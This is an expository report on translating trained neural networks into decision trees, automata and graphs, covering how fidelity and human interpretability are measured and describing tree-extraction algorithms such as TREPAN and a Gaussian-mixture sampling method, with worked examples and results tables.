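# Translating deep neural networks into decision trees, automata and graphs: how faithful and how readable the results are

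## What it means to translate a network into a smaller symbolic model

Model translation explains a trained neural network by building a second model that is small enough for a person to read and whose outputs match the network's across a whole dataset. Researchers then study the second model in place of the network. The original network is called the teacher network, or teacher. The second model is called the surrogate, though papers often call it the student. Surrogates are usually symbolic, which means they consist of explicit states, parts or tests, such as "cholesterol above 200", rather than the numbers that make up a network.

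### What a network computes

A neural network is a function built from layers of simple units. The input layer holds the features of one case, such as a patient's age or the brightness of a pixel. Each unit in a later layer multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the sum, often one that maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The output layer gives the answer, typically with one unit per class. The layers in between are called hidden layers, and a deep network has several. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs fit a set of labelled examples.

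The rules a very small network follows can be read directly from its weights. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, gives an example with five on/off inputs, x1 to x5, and no hidden layer. The weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and the bias is −9. The output is 1 whenever the bias plus the weights of the inputs that are on exceeds zero. If x1 and x2 are on and x5 is off, the sum is at least 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, whatever x3 and x4 are, so the output is 1. By the same arithmetic, the output is also 1 if x1 and x3 are on and x5 is off, or if x1, x2 and x3 are all on. These three rules cover every case in which the output is 1.

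Hidden layers make this difficult, for several reasons that Craven gives. There are too many weights to inspect, with hundreds or thousands in the networks of 1996 (a speech network from 2015 already had about 85 million). The effect of one input can depend on the values of the others, and can even change direction. A hidden unit may not represent anything a doctor or an engineer would recognise, because a meaningful feature is often spread over many units, each of which also contributes to other features. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, add that the middle layers are the hardest to understand. One can work out what activates a unit in the first hidden layer and how a unit in the last one affects the output, but both are obscure for the units in between. They conclude that it is wise to give up on explaining a network's decisions by examining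 individual units.

### Trees, automata and graphs

A decision tree classifies a case by a series of tests, starting at the root. Each outcome leads along a branch to another test or to a leaf, which holds the prediction. In a small tree that Craven made up for heart disease, the root tests the patient's resting electrocardiogram (normal, abnormal or hypertrophy), further tests check the patient's sex and whether cholesterol exceeds 200, and every leaf is labelled either "disease" or "okay". A reader can follow one patient's path from root to leaf and see which tests led to the prediction.

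The five-input network can also be written as a decision tree. If x1 is off, the output is 0. If x1 is on and x5 is off, the output is 1 when x2 or x3 is on. If x1 and x5 are both on, the output is 1 only when x2 and x3 are both on. With one input tested at each node, the tree has six tests and seven leaves, and it agrees with the network on all 32 possible inputs.

A finite automaton suits networks that read sequences. Such a network, called a recurrent network, takes in one symbol at a time and updates a vector, the hidden state, that stores what it has read so far. An automaton also moves through a sequence symbol by symbol, but it has only a fixed number of states to move between. The formal definition, which Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep Learning*, set out in their field guide to explanation methods, has five components:

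- a set of symbols that can occur in a sequence;
- a finite set of states;
- one state in which reading starts;
- a transition function, which gives the next state for every pair of current state and symbol;
- a set of final states (a sequence that ends in one of them counts as accepted).

An automaton with two states, "even" and "odd", can accept exactly those sequences of a's and b's that contain an even number of a's. It starts in "even", switches state when it reads an a, and stays in the same state when it reads a b. "Even" is the only final state. On the sequence a, b, a, the automaton moves to "odd", stays there, and returns to "even", so it accepts the sequence. It rejects a, b, b because it ends in "odd".

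A graph consists of nodes joined by edges. Ras and colleagues describe graphs that researchers extract from image networks, in which a node stands for a pattern that corresponds to part of an object, and an edge means that two patterns become active together or lie next to each other in the picture. A toy graph for cats might have nodes for ear, eye and nose, with one edge from ear to eye and another from eye to nose. Such a graph imitates the network more loosely than a tree or an automaton does. It records which parts the network's inner layers respond to and where they lie, but it does not by itself output "cat". To compare it with the network's answers, someone has to add a rule that turns parts into a class.

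### The task

A tree can hold what a network has learned, even though the two have no components in common, if we think of knowledge as a mapping from input vectors to output vectors. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) proposes this view. People tend to identify a model's knowledge with its weights, the paper argues, which makes it hard to see how the model's form could change while its knowledge stays the same.

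Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, gives the task a precise form. Call the teacher f and the surrogate g. Let G be the class of models allowed as surrogates, for example all decision trees with at most eight leaves, and let D be the distribution from which inputs come. The aim is to find the g in G that minimises

error(g) = P[ g(x) ≠ f(x) ], with x drawn from D,

which is the probability that surrogate and teacher disagree on an input. (For teachers that output a number, a measure of distance takes the place of "≠".)

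The true label is deliberately left out of this formula. Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, retell a well-known experiment in which researchers trained a classifier on pictures where wolves always stood in snow and huskies never did. The classifier then mistook huskies in snow for wolves. A good surrogate of that classifier should make the same mistake, and with luck it will contain a visible test for snow.

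The error depends on D as well as on the two models. Suppose G allows only three leaves, and a tree for the five-input network outputs 0 if x1 is off, 1 if x1 is on and x5 is off, and 0 if both are on. When all 32 inputs are equally likely, the tree disagrees with the network on four of them, an error of 12.5%. If D contains only the inputs in which x2 and x3 are both on, the same tree is wrong on two of eight, or 25%.

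The simplest method in practice is to train an ordinary decision tree on the network's predictions instead of the true labels. The documentation of *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for querying explanations, trains a network on the true labels, then fits a tree of depth three at most to its predictions on the data. The depth limit is meant to keep the tree readable, and it is one way of choosing G. Another is to penalize complexity. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) writes the goal as a term for poor fit plus λ times a term for size, such as tree depth or the number of rules, so a larger λ gives a simpler surrogate that matches the network less closely.

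### One surrogate for everything, or one for each case

In their field guide, Ras and colleagues sort explanation methods into three families. Visualisation methods highlight the parts of an input that influenced the output. Intrinsic methods build the explanation into the network from the start. Model distillation trains a separate, transparent model to mimic the network. Distillation includes model translation, the subject of this report, which replicates the network's behaviour across an entire dataset, and local approximation, which replicates it only on a small subset of similar inputs. The guide places trees, automata and graphs under translation, along with rule-based and causal models.

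The best-known local method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). To explain one prediction, it makes many altered copies of the input, such as a text with some words deleted, and runs the teacher on each copy. It then fits a simple model, often a weighted sum, to the results, giving more influence to copies closer to the original. LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, Πx) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g matches the teacher f near the input x, Πx measures how near each copy is to x, and Ω penalises complexity. The weights in the sum show which words counted for or against the prediction.

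The case for a local surrogate is that a teacher's behaviour in a small region is often much simpler than its behaviour overall, and that an analyst may care about only one region, such as patients with a particular cancer. *Context-Adaptive Inference* also warns that a single surrogate for the whole domain can smooth away distinct regimes. But Frosst and Hinton object that LIME needs a new model for every area of interest. Even an accurate local surrogate may not apply to the next case, and a reader who has ten local explanations still has to guess what happens between them. A global surrogate covers every case, but it may be wrong about the one that matters to the analyst.

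The boundaries between these categories are not firm. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues note that LIME could equally be classed as a perturbation method, since it works by altering inputs. Definitions of global surrogates also vary. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes "global surrogate explanations" as approximating the teacher across the entire feature space, which covers much more than a dataset. Most feature spaces contain vast numbers of inputs that resemble nothing in the data, and a surrogate can disagree with its teacher on those inputs without anyone noticing.

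### Querying the teacher, or reading its weights

Some translation methods treat the teacher as a black box. They run it on chosen inputs, record the outputs, and learn a surrogate from those pairs. Older papers call these methods pedagogical, and call methods that use the network's weights or the activations of its units decompositional. *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (2011) calls mixtures of the two eclectic.

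Craven illustrates the decompositional way with a network of five inputs, three hidden units and one output. The method first finds a rule for each unit separately: the first hidden unit is on when x1 and x2 are on, the second when x2, x3 and x4 are on, the third when x5 is on, and the output is 1 when any hidden unit is on. Substitution then gives a description in terms of the inputs alone. All this assumes that every hidden unit is close to fully on or fully off, which many networks do not satisfy. (Craven calls such methods "local", meaning unit by unit, which has nothing to do with LIME's sense of the word.)

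Craven and Shavlik point out in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* that querying a network places no requirements on its architecture or training, and would work on other opaque models. Querying can also produce as many labelled examples as needed. However, two networks with identical outputs get the same surrogate, even if they work very differently inside. Ras and colleagues therefore describe a distilled model's explanation as a hypothesis about why the network chose a label, and they don't expect it to give deep insight into the network's internal representations.

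In Boix-Adserà's definition, the algorithm receives the whole teacher, including its weights, so it can learn at least as much as it could from labelled examples alone. But the weights are not available when a model's owner offers it only through an online interface.

### Where the idea came from

The first methods extracted if-then rules. Craven counts Saito and Nakano's 1988 work among the earliest. They searched through combinations of conditions and tested each candidate rule against the network. With n on/off features there are 3ⁿ candidates, because a rule can require each feature to be on, require it to be off, or ignore it. Twenty features give about 3.5 billion. Saito and Nakano therefore capped the number of conditions and tried only combinations that occurred in the training data. Several groups refined the search in the early 1990s. In 1994 Craven and Shavlik proposed treating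 extraction as a learning problem, where the thing to learn is the network's function. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) credits them with introducing the pedagogical approach and Andrews and colleagues with naming it a year later. This work led to Craven and Shavlik's tree-growing algorithm, TREPAN.

A second line of research aimed to make models smaller and faster rather than readable. Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) compressed large ensembles, groups of models that predict together, for settings with little storage or computing power, such as hearing aids. Hinton and colleagues took up the idea in 2015 and called their version distillation. The terminology has been inconsistent ever since, and *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) lists model compression, compact approximations, mimicking models and teacher-student models as names for related ideas. Frosst and Hinton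 combined the two lines of research in 2017 by using distillation to train a decision tree.

Compression and explanation can both involve training a smaller model to match a large network's outputs, so success at one is easily mistaken for success at the other. Hinton and colleagues trained a large network on handwritten digits that made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network, with two hidden layers of 800 units, made 146 errors when trained in the usual way and 74 when it also learned to match the large network's outputs. The smaller network compresses the large one very well but doesn't explain it, because nobody can read 1,600 hidden units either. Suh and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, point out that when the smaller model is a tree or a logic circuit, its form limits it, whatever its size.

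Suh and Jha's own experiments also show that a readable circuit can differ from the network it was distilled from. They distilled networks into circuits of logic gates on 20 tabular datasets, aiming to make the circuits more accurate, and in some cases the circuit was more accurate than the original network. The extra accuracy is useful if the circuit will replace the network. But a more accurate circuit must disagree with the network on some inputs, and it cannot explain the network's outputs on those inputs.

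## How fidelity and interpretability are measured

To measure fidelity, researchers run the teacher and the surrogate on the same inputs and compare the outputs. Interpretability is harder to measure because it depends on the reader as well as the model. Many researchers count the surrogate's parts instead, and relatively few have tested such models on people.

### Measures of fidelity

When the teacher assigns classes, the usual measure is the agreement rate, which is the share of test inputs that both models put in the same class:

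fidelity = (number of test inputs x with g(x) = f(x)) / (number of test inputs).

This estimates 1 − error(g), where error(g) is the probability of disagreement in Boix-Adserà's definition.

A high agreement rate can mean very little. Suppose a bank's network outputs "no" for 900 of 1,000 loan applications and "yes" for the other 100. A tree with a single leaf that always outputs "no" agrees with the network 90% of the time, although it contains no tests and explains nothing. A second tree has one test, which sends 900 applications to a "no" leaf and 100 to a "yes" leaf. The network's output matches the leaf for 870 of the 900 and 70 of the 100, so the agreement rate is 94%, which looks like a small improvement on the single-leaf tree.

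Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the two models assigned classes independently, each at its own overall rates. A perfect match gives a κ of 1. For the one-leaf tree, p_e is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so κ is 0. For the two-leaf tree, p_e is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so κ is 0.12 / 0.18, or about 0.67.

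The F1 score deals with the same problem by looking at one class, usually the rarer one, and treating the teacher's labels as correct. Precision is the share of the surrogate's "yes" outputs that the teacher also labels "yes". Recall is the share of the teacher's "yes" outputs that the surrogate reproduces. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For the class "yes", the two-leaf tree's precision and recall are both 0.7, so its F1 is also 0.7. The one-leaf tree never outputs "yes", so its F1 is 0. The two-leaf tree's F1 for the class "no" is about 0.97, so an F1 score means little unless the paper names the class.

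If there are hundreds of classes, a surrogate may rank the teacher's choice second or third, which the agreement rate counts as a miss. Top-k agreement, a more lenient measure, is the share of inputs for which the teacher's class is among the surrogate's k highest-ranked classes. The score never falls as k grows, and it reaches 100% when k equals the number of classes.

A teacher that outputs a number, such as a price, will almost never match its surrogate exactly, so researchers measure the distance between the two. The mean squared error is the average of (f(x) − g(x))² over the test inputs. Its size depends on the units, and many papers therefore report R²:

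R² = 1 − (mean squared error between f and g) / (variance of f's outputs).

R² already compares the surrogate with a trivial baseline that always outputs the teacher's average. That baseline scores 0, a perfect surrogate scores 1, and a surrogate worse than the baseline scores below 0.

All these measures describe the surrogate as a whole, but understanding a single case requires knowing how far to trust the leaf it reaches. *ReasonX* defines fidelity at a leaf as the estimated probability that the teacher assigns the leaf's class to an input that reaches it. In the loan example, it is about 97% at the "no" leaf and 70% at the "yes" leaf. The overall 94% is the average of the two, weighted by how many inputs reach each leaf, so it greatly overstates fidelity for an application that ends at "yes". Estimates for single leaves are also less certain, since a leaf reached by only ten test inputs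 gives only ten comparisons.

### The same surrogate on different inputs

Like the error in the previous section, all these scores change with the inputs. If the bank used the two-leaf tree at an office where half the applications reach the "yes" leaf, agreement would fall from 94% to about 83%, even if both leaves were as reliable as before.

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measured such a change on California house prices, using a linear surrogate (a weighted sum of the input features plus a constant). Eshbaugh calls the R² between a network and its best linear surrogate the linearity score. Both models were trained on the middle 80% of the income range. The score was about 0.65 on new cases from that range and about the same on the richest 10%, but 0.289 on the poorest 10%.

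Eshbaugh concludes that the network behaves very nonlinearly at low incomes. That may be right, but R² would also fall if the network's outputs varied less there, because R² measures error relative to the variance of those outputs. Also reporting the mean squared error between the two models would help distinguish these explanations.

A low score can also mean that the surrogate has the wrong form. In a test on artificial data, Eshbaugh trained a network to predict x·sin(x), with some noise, for x between −4 and 4. The network fitted the curve with an R² of 0.98, but its linear surrogate scored −0.01. The curve is symmetric around zero, so the best straight line through it is flat. A tree that split the range into several pieces would have done much better.

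### Fidelity and accuracy

Accuracy measures how well a model's predictions match the true labels, and fidelity how well they match those of the teacher, the original network. In 1995, Andrews and colleagues included both in a framework for judging rules extracted from networks, along with comprehensibility and consistency (whether rules from different training runs classify test cases the same way). In *Rule Extraction*, Zhou (2004) argued that accuracy and fidelity can conflict.

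Fidelity and accuracy conflict when the network gets an input wrong, because the rules cannot match both the network's output and the true label. Several groups had found that extracted rules classified new cases better than the network did, and Zhou points out that raising the fidelity of such rules to 100% would lower their accuracy to the network's level. An algorithm that Zhou had published with colleagues could produce rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy, or the reverse, depending on its settings, and the framework gave no reason to prefer either.

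Zhou's solution is to choose between fidelity and accuracy according to what the rules are for. People who want an accurate, readable model, and use the network only as a tool for finding one, should ignore fidelity. People who want to understand the network should ignore accuracy, since rules that are more accurate than the network do not show how it works. Zhou considered the first aim the main one. Translating a network in order to explain it serves the second.

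*Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?* notes that a surrogate with no loss of accuracy must lose some fidelity unless the teacher is a perfect solution to the task and the only one. The second requirement matters in control problems, where two actions may be equally good and a surrogate can choose differently from its teacher without performing worse.

The conflict between fidelity and accuracy is limited, because a surrogate's accuracy can differ from its teacher's by no more than the share of inputs on which they disagree. If the teacher is right on 90% of inputs and fidelity is 95%, the surrogate is right on between 85% and 95%. A poor surrogate of a good teacher can usually improve on both measures, and choosing between them matters only when the remaining disagreements are mostly the teacher's mistakes.

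For numeric outputs, a surrogate can match a network with a high R² and still be much less accurate than the network. Eshbaugh trained three models on a dataset of medical insurance costs: a small network, a linear baseline fitted to the true costs, and a linear surrogate fitted to the network's outputs. The surrogate matched the network with an R² of 0.92. Against the true costs, the network had an R² of 0.87, the baseline 0.78 and the surrogate 0.67.

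The surrogate predictably lost to the baseline, because no weighted sum can have a smaller squared error than linear regression on the data the regression is fitted to. In this test of one small network on one dataset, the surrogate left 8% of the variance in the network's outputs unexplained, and the network's whole advantage over the baseline was only 0.09. The surrogate would still be a reasonable guide to what the network outputs, but someone who used it to find out why the network predicts costs so well could miss most of the answer.

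### Counting parts

The simplest measures of interpretability are counts. Andrews and colleagues measure the comprehensibility of a set of rules by the number of rules and the number of conditions in each. For trees, researchers count the leaves or nodes, or measure the depth, which is the largest number of tests between the root and a leaf. For a formula or a program, they can count symbols. Counts are easy to compute, and a training algorithm can penalise them directly.

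But the same function gets different counts in different forms. The five-input network from the previous section can be written as a tree with seven leaves, six tests and a depth of four, or as three rules with three conditions each. The totals also don't show how much a person has to read to check one prediction, which is much less work than understanding the whole tree. If all 32 inputs are equally likely, a reader goes through an average of 2.25 of the tree's six tests, because half the inputs stop at the first one.

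### Tests with people

Researchers can instead ask people to use a model and record how long they take and how often they are right. Typical tasks are to predict the model's output for a case (simulation), to check whether a given output or statement is consistent with the model (verification), and to work out whether the output would change if one input changed (a counterfactual question).

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables, binary trees, ordinary if-then rules and oblique rules, whose conditions involve weighted sums of features. The participants were business students with no experience of these formats. They classified cases, checked statements against a model and judged whether two models were equivalent, while the researchers measured their accuracy, response time and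 confidence. Decision tables in which exactly one entry applies to each case performed best. This suggests that trees, though often described as the most readable models, are not always so, at least for beginners.

In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) studied only trees and varied their structure. They wrote 98 questions about trees with 3 to 11 leaves that sort animals into familiar classes such as mammals and birds. The 69 respondents were students, data-mining experts and other computing specialists, and 52 of them answered every question.

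Across 11 trees, the number of leaves had a correlation of 0.97 with people's average rating of how hard a tree was to comprehend. The correlation for depth was 0.57, and depth had no consistent effect once the number of leaves was fixed. In a direct comparison, over 90% of respondents found a tree with 4 leaves easier than one with 10. But all these trees were small, and none had an average rating as bad as "difficult", so the study doesn't show how hard people would find trees with 50 or 500 leaves.

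How hard a question was to answer depended more on the depth of the deepest leaf it required than on the size of the whole tree. When people had to classify an animal, going one level deeper significantly increased response time in 13 of 18 comparisons and perceived difficulty in 16 of 18. Piltaver and colleagues recommend putting the most common and most important cases near the root, where they need few tests.

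Presentation and experience had large effects too. On a scale from −3 to 3, respondents preferred the tree with 4 leaves to the one with 10 by an average of 1.92. They preferred a drawn tree to the same tree in plain text by 2.31, and meaningful names to meaningless ones by 1.54, differences that leaf counts don't measure. When asked to find an unusual property of a class, such as birds that cannot fly, experts answered correctly 89% of the time and students 64%.

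Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, asked which kinds of complexity slow people down. They wrote decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules, by hand to control their structure. The rules concerned aliens' food preferences or medical treatment, so participants could not rely on prior knowledge. The team recruited 900 people online, 150 for each of six experiments, and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not get distracted.

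New concepts, which are terms that a rule set defines from several observations and then uses in later rules, slowed people the most. Going from one new concept to five added around 20 seconds to the response time. Longer rule sets added around 10 seconds, and repeating the same conditions in more rules had no significant effect. The researchers were surprised that people were also faster when the rules spelled out a recurring condition each time than when they gave it a name, even though naming it makes the model shorter.

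None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues suspect this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed. They also cite a study of house-price predictions by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people simulated longer explanations less accurately. Complexity may therefore reduce readers' accuracy as well as their speed.

### Computed substitutes for human tests

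Studies with people are slow and expensive, so Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, propose two measurements that a computer can make alone. They studied policies, functions that choose an action in each situation, for example in a video game. They use the time a policy needs to choose an action as a proxy for the effort of working out one decision by hand, and its size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it.

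Software libraries distort both numbers because they run some kinds of model much more efficiently than others. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfold" each policy into plain Python that performs one operation at a time. For example, a linear policy for a car that has to get up a hill becomes three weighted sums of the car's position and speed, followed by comparisons to find the largest. Without unfolding, policies of the same type got almost the same scores regardless of size.

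The team distilled expert networks into about 40,000 policies: weighted sums, trees, trees whose tests use weighted sums, and very small networks. Trees were faster than the small networks because each decision follows only one path through the tree, but some networks took fewer bytes than trees with a similar number of parameters. The type that offered the best compromise between reward and simplicity depended on the task. It was a small network in a spacecraft-landing game and a tree in Pong.

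Kohler and colleagues argue that the two measurements lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies, but they did not test their own policies on people. A processor is also a poor model of a reader in at least one respect, because it multiplies a speed by 30.83 about as easily as it compares the speed with a threshold, while a person finds the multiplication harder. Neither measurement accounts for whether the variables have sensible names.

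### When people can read a faithful tree and still predict badly

A readable, high-fidelity translation does not guarantee that people can predict the original network's output. In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict income, house prices and heart disease from four or five features, then distilled each network into a tree. The trees matched their networks on about 97% of cases. For each dataset, 43 participants guessed the network's output on 20 cases, first without seeing the tree and then with it. One group could only read the tree. A second wrote and edited the rules, which the system turned into the network, and a third did the same with suggestions from the AI.

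| Dataset | Read only: without tree → with tree | Wrote rules | Wrote rules with AI suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 66.6% → 77.1% | 80.6% → 87.5% | 81.4% → 91.9% |
| House prices | 61.6% → 61.9% | 82.5% → 89.6% | 80.6% → 87.6% |
| Heart disease | 60.5% → 74.4% | 89.2% → 92.8% | 84.4% → 93.9% |

Following the tree mechanically would have given the right answer about 97% of the time. The people who could only read it did far worse, and the tree hardly helped them with house prices. One complained that some branches made no sense, such as one where extra bedrooms lowered the price.

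The gap between the groups overstates the benefit of editing. Those who wrote rules were predicting a network built from their own rules, which is easier than predicting an unfamiliar one. Chen and colleagues had also given all participants guideline rules based on different data from the original network's training data, so the read-only group faced a network that contradicted what they had just learned. The read-only group's trees differed from the guidelines by 13.7 edits on average, against 3.1 for the group that wrote rules unaided. This mismatch, which neither fidelity nor leaf counts would detect, was deliberate, but it resembles the situation of a doctor or loan officer whose own knowledge conflicts with a model's rules.

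## Growing a decision tree by querying the network

Standard decision tree learners, such as CART and C4.5, start with all the training examples at the root and choose the test that best separates the classes. They send each example down the matching branch and repeat the procedure with the examples at each new node. This approach is greedy, because it picks the best test for the current node without considering later tests. It also runs out of data quickly. A dataset of 303 patients leaves about 19 per node after four successive even splits, and a test chosen from so few patients may reflect only chance.

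A tree that imitates a network doesn't have this problem, because the network can label any input, including invented patients. An algorithm can generate inputs that would reach a given node, run the network on them, and choose the next test from thousands of cases instead of 19. The quality of the tree depends on how the algorithm generates those inputs.

### TREPAN

Craven and Shavlik's 1995 algorithm, TREPAN, uses an "oracle", a routine that returns the network's class for any input. It first replaces the true labels of the training examples with the network's, then queries the oracle again to choose each test and decide which nodes should be leaves.

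A query can be a complete input or just a set of constraints, such as "male, with cholesterol above 200". Given constraints, the oracle generates a random input that satisfies them and returns the network's class for it. It draws each value from that feature's distribution in the training data, using frequency counts for categories and a smoothed histogram for continuous features. The constraints at a node are the outcomes of the tests on the path from the root, so every generated input would reach that node. In the published experiments, TREPAN used at least 1,000 cases to choose each test, and generated inputs wherever there were too few real ones.

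C4.5 finishes one branch before it starts the next. TREPAN instead expands whichever node offers the most room to improve fidelity. It scores each node n by

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach(n) is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at n, and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the tree and the network agree. The score is therefore the share of all inputs that the tree gets wrong at that node. A node that receives 40% of inputs and has 95% fidelity scores 0.02. One that receives 10% and has 60% fidelity scores 0.04, so TREPAN expands it first. The order matters because the user limits the size of the tree, and the most useful tests should come before the limit does.

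TREPAN can use m-of-n tests, which an input passes if at least m of n listed conditions hold. With these tests, the tree for the first section's five-input network needs two tests instead of six. The root tests x1 and, if x1 is on, the next node tests 2-of-{x2, x3, not x5}. The tree outputs 1 if an input passes both tests and 0 otherwise.

TREPAN builds an m-of-n test by starting with the single condition that has the highest gain ratio, which measures how well a test separates the classes. It then adds conditions one at a time, keeping m the same or raising it by one, as long as the gain ratio improves. For example, it could go from x2 to 1-of-{x2, x3} and then to 2-of-{x2, x3, not x5}. TREPAN does not use the same feature in two m-of-n tests on one path, because the oracle might then have to solve a hard logic problem to generate an input that satisfies both.

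A node becomes a leaf when the network very probably assigns the same class to nearly all the inputs that reach it. More precisely, the probability that the most common class makes up less than 1 − ε of those inputs must be below δ. Craven and Shavlik set both ε and δ to 0.05. If 5% of the inputs at a node belonged to another class, 59 random queries would all miss those inputs less than 5% of the time, so about 60 unanimous answers are enough. Growth also stops when the tree reaches its size limit, 15 tests in the experiments.

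Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on networks with at most one hidden layer, trained on four datasets: heart disease (303 patients), voting records of members of the US Congress (435 examples), protein-coding regions of DNA (20,000 examples), and promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins (468 examples). The table counts an m-of-n test as n symbols and an ordinary test as one.

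| Dataset | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests: C4.5 / TREPAN | Symbols: C4.5 / TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 / 11.8 | 17.5 / 20.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 / 9.2 | 11.2 / 23.8 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 / 10.0 | 155.0 / 36.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 / 11.2 | 20.1 / 20.8 |

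TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four datasets, and the difference was statistically significant on all but promoters. They also had fewer tests, though the 15-test limit applied only to TREPAN. TREPAN's tree used far fewer symbols for protein coding, about the same number for voting, and more for the other two. The promoter tree is the weakest explanation of its network, because its predictions differ from the network's on one sequence in seven.

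These results do not show how much the invented inputs helped. C4.5 learned from the true labels, so TREPAN's advantage may be partly due to learning from the network's labels. A better baseline is an ordinary tree fitted to the network's labels on the real examples, the method *ReasonX* documents.

### Sampling inside a node

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, used this baseline to test an algorithm that invents inputs differently. TREPAN draws each feature separately, so it can give a toddler's height to someone with an adult's weight. Bastani and colleagues instead fit a Gaussian mixture to the training inputs, which describes the data as several overlapping bell-shaped clouds:

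p(x) = Σⱼ φⱼ ∏ᵢ N(xᵢ; μⱼᵢ, σⱼᵢ).

Here φⱼ is the share of the data in cloud j, and μⱼᵢ and σⱼᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of feature i in that cloud. The features are independent within a cloud, but the mixture can still represent a link between them. For example, it can link height and weight by having one cloud centered where both are low and another where both are high.

The tree uses only axis-aligned splits, which compare one feature with one threshold, so the path to any node restricts each feature to an interval, sᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ tᵢ. A simple way to get inputs inside these intervals is to sample from the whole distribution and discard the rest. Breiman and Shang's born-again trees, a 1996 method for replacing a group of trees with a single tree, use this approach. If one input in 1,000 reaches a node, the method discards 999 of every 1,000 draws, so deep nodes get few new examples.

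Bastani and colleagues sample inside the node directly. They first work out how much of each cloud lies within the intervals:

φ̃ⱼ ∝ φⱼ ∏ᵢ [Φ((tᵢ − μⱼᵢ)/σⱼᵢ) − Φ((sᵢ − μⱼᵢ)/σⱼᵢ)],

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. They pick a cloud at random with these new weights, then draw each feature from the cloud's Gaussian, truncated at the ends of the interval. Suppose age is the only feature, and two equally large clouds have means of 30 and 60 and standard deviations of 10. At a node for people over 50, about 2% of the younger cloud and 84% of the older one qualify. The algorithm therefore draws from the older cloud about 97% of the time, and every draw is over 50.

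The algorithm chooses splits by Gini impurity, which is the chance that the teacher puts two random inputs from the node in different classes. For a set of constraints C, the impurity weighted by how many inputs satisfy C is

H(f, C) = (1 − Σ_y Pr[f(x) = y | C]²) × Pr[C].

The gain from splitting node N on feature i at threshold t is the reduction in this quantity:

G(i, t) = H(f, C_N) − H(f, C_N and xᵢ ≤ t) − H(f, C_N and xᵢ > t).

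Suppose the teacher puts half of all inputs in each of two classes, so H is 0.5 at the root. A split sends half the inputs to each side, and 90% of the inputs on each side belong to one class. Each side has an H of (1 − 0.81 − 0.01) × 0.5 = 0.09, so the gain is 0.5 − 0.18 = 0.32. The algorithm finds the best split for every leaf and expands the leaf with the highest gain. Because H is multiplied by the share of inputs that reach the node, leaves that receive more inputs tend to be expanded first, much as in TREPAN.

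Bastani and colleagues prove that, as the number of samples per node, n, grows, the extracted tree converges to T*, the tree that the same greedy procedure would build with exact probabilities. For any ε and δ above zero, there is an n for which the extracted tree agrees with T* on at least 1 − ε of inputs, with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof assumes that the input distribution is continuous and bounded and that no two splits tie for best.

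The theorem does not establish how closely T* matches the teacher. T* has a limited number of nodes, and a greedy procedure can miss useful combinations of tests. If the teacher's output is 1 when exactly one of two features is on, neither feature may be informative by itself, and the procedure may choose an irrelevant feature ahead of both. More samples do not solve this. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* suggests replacing the greedy procedure with solvers that search for the best tree of a given size, using the teacher's labels instead of the true ones.

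Bastani and colleagues compared this approach with CART on 12 problems. The invented inputs raised fidelity on all of them, though most of the gains were small for the five neural-network teachers.

| Network trained on | Examples | Measure | With invented inputs | CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 569 | F1 | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Skin disease | 366 | F1 | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer | 97 | F1 | 0.842 | 0.820 |
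| Car fuel economy | 398 | Mean squared error | 2.37 | 2.59 |
| Student grades | 382 | Mean squared error | 4.27 | 5.10 |

All these datasets are small, and extra inputs should help most when data is scarce. The student-grades network also remained hard to imitate. The tree's mean squared error was 4.27, so it typically missed the network's output by about two points on a 20-point scale.

### How many queries a split needs

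If the inputs are random, two runs of the algorithm can produce different trees for the same teacher. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from one model and counted how often nodes in the same position had the same feature and threshold. Sampling directly inside nodes made the trees much more stable than born-again trees. With 2,000 samples, 52% of nodes matched, against 22% for born-again trees. With 20,000 samples, the figures were 67% and 25%.

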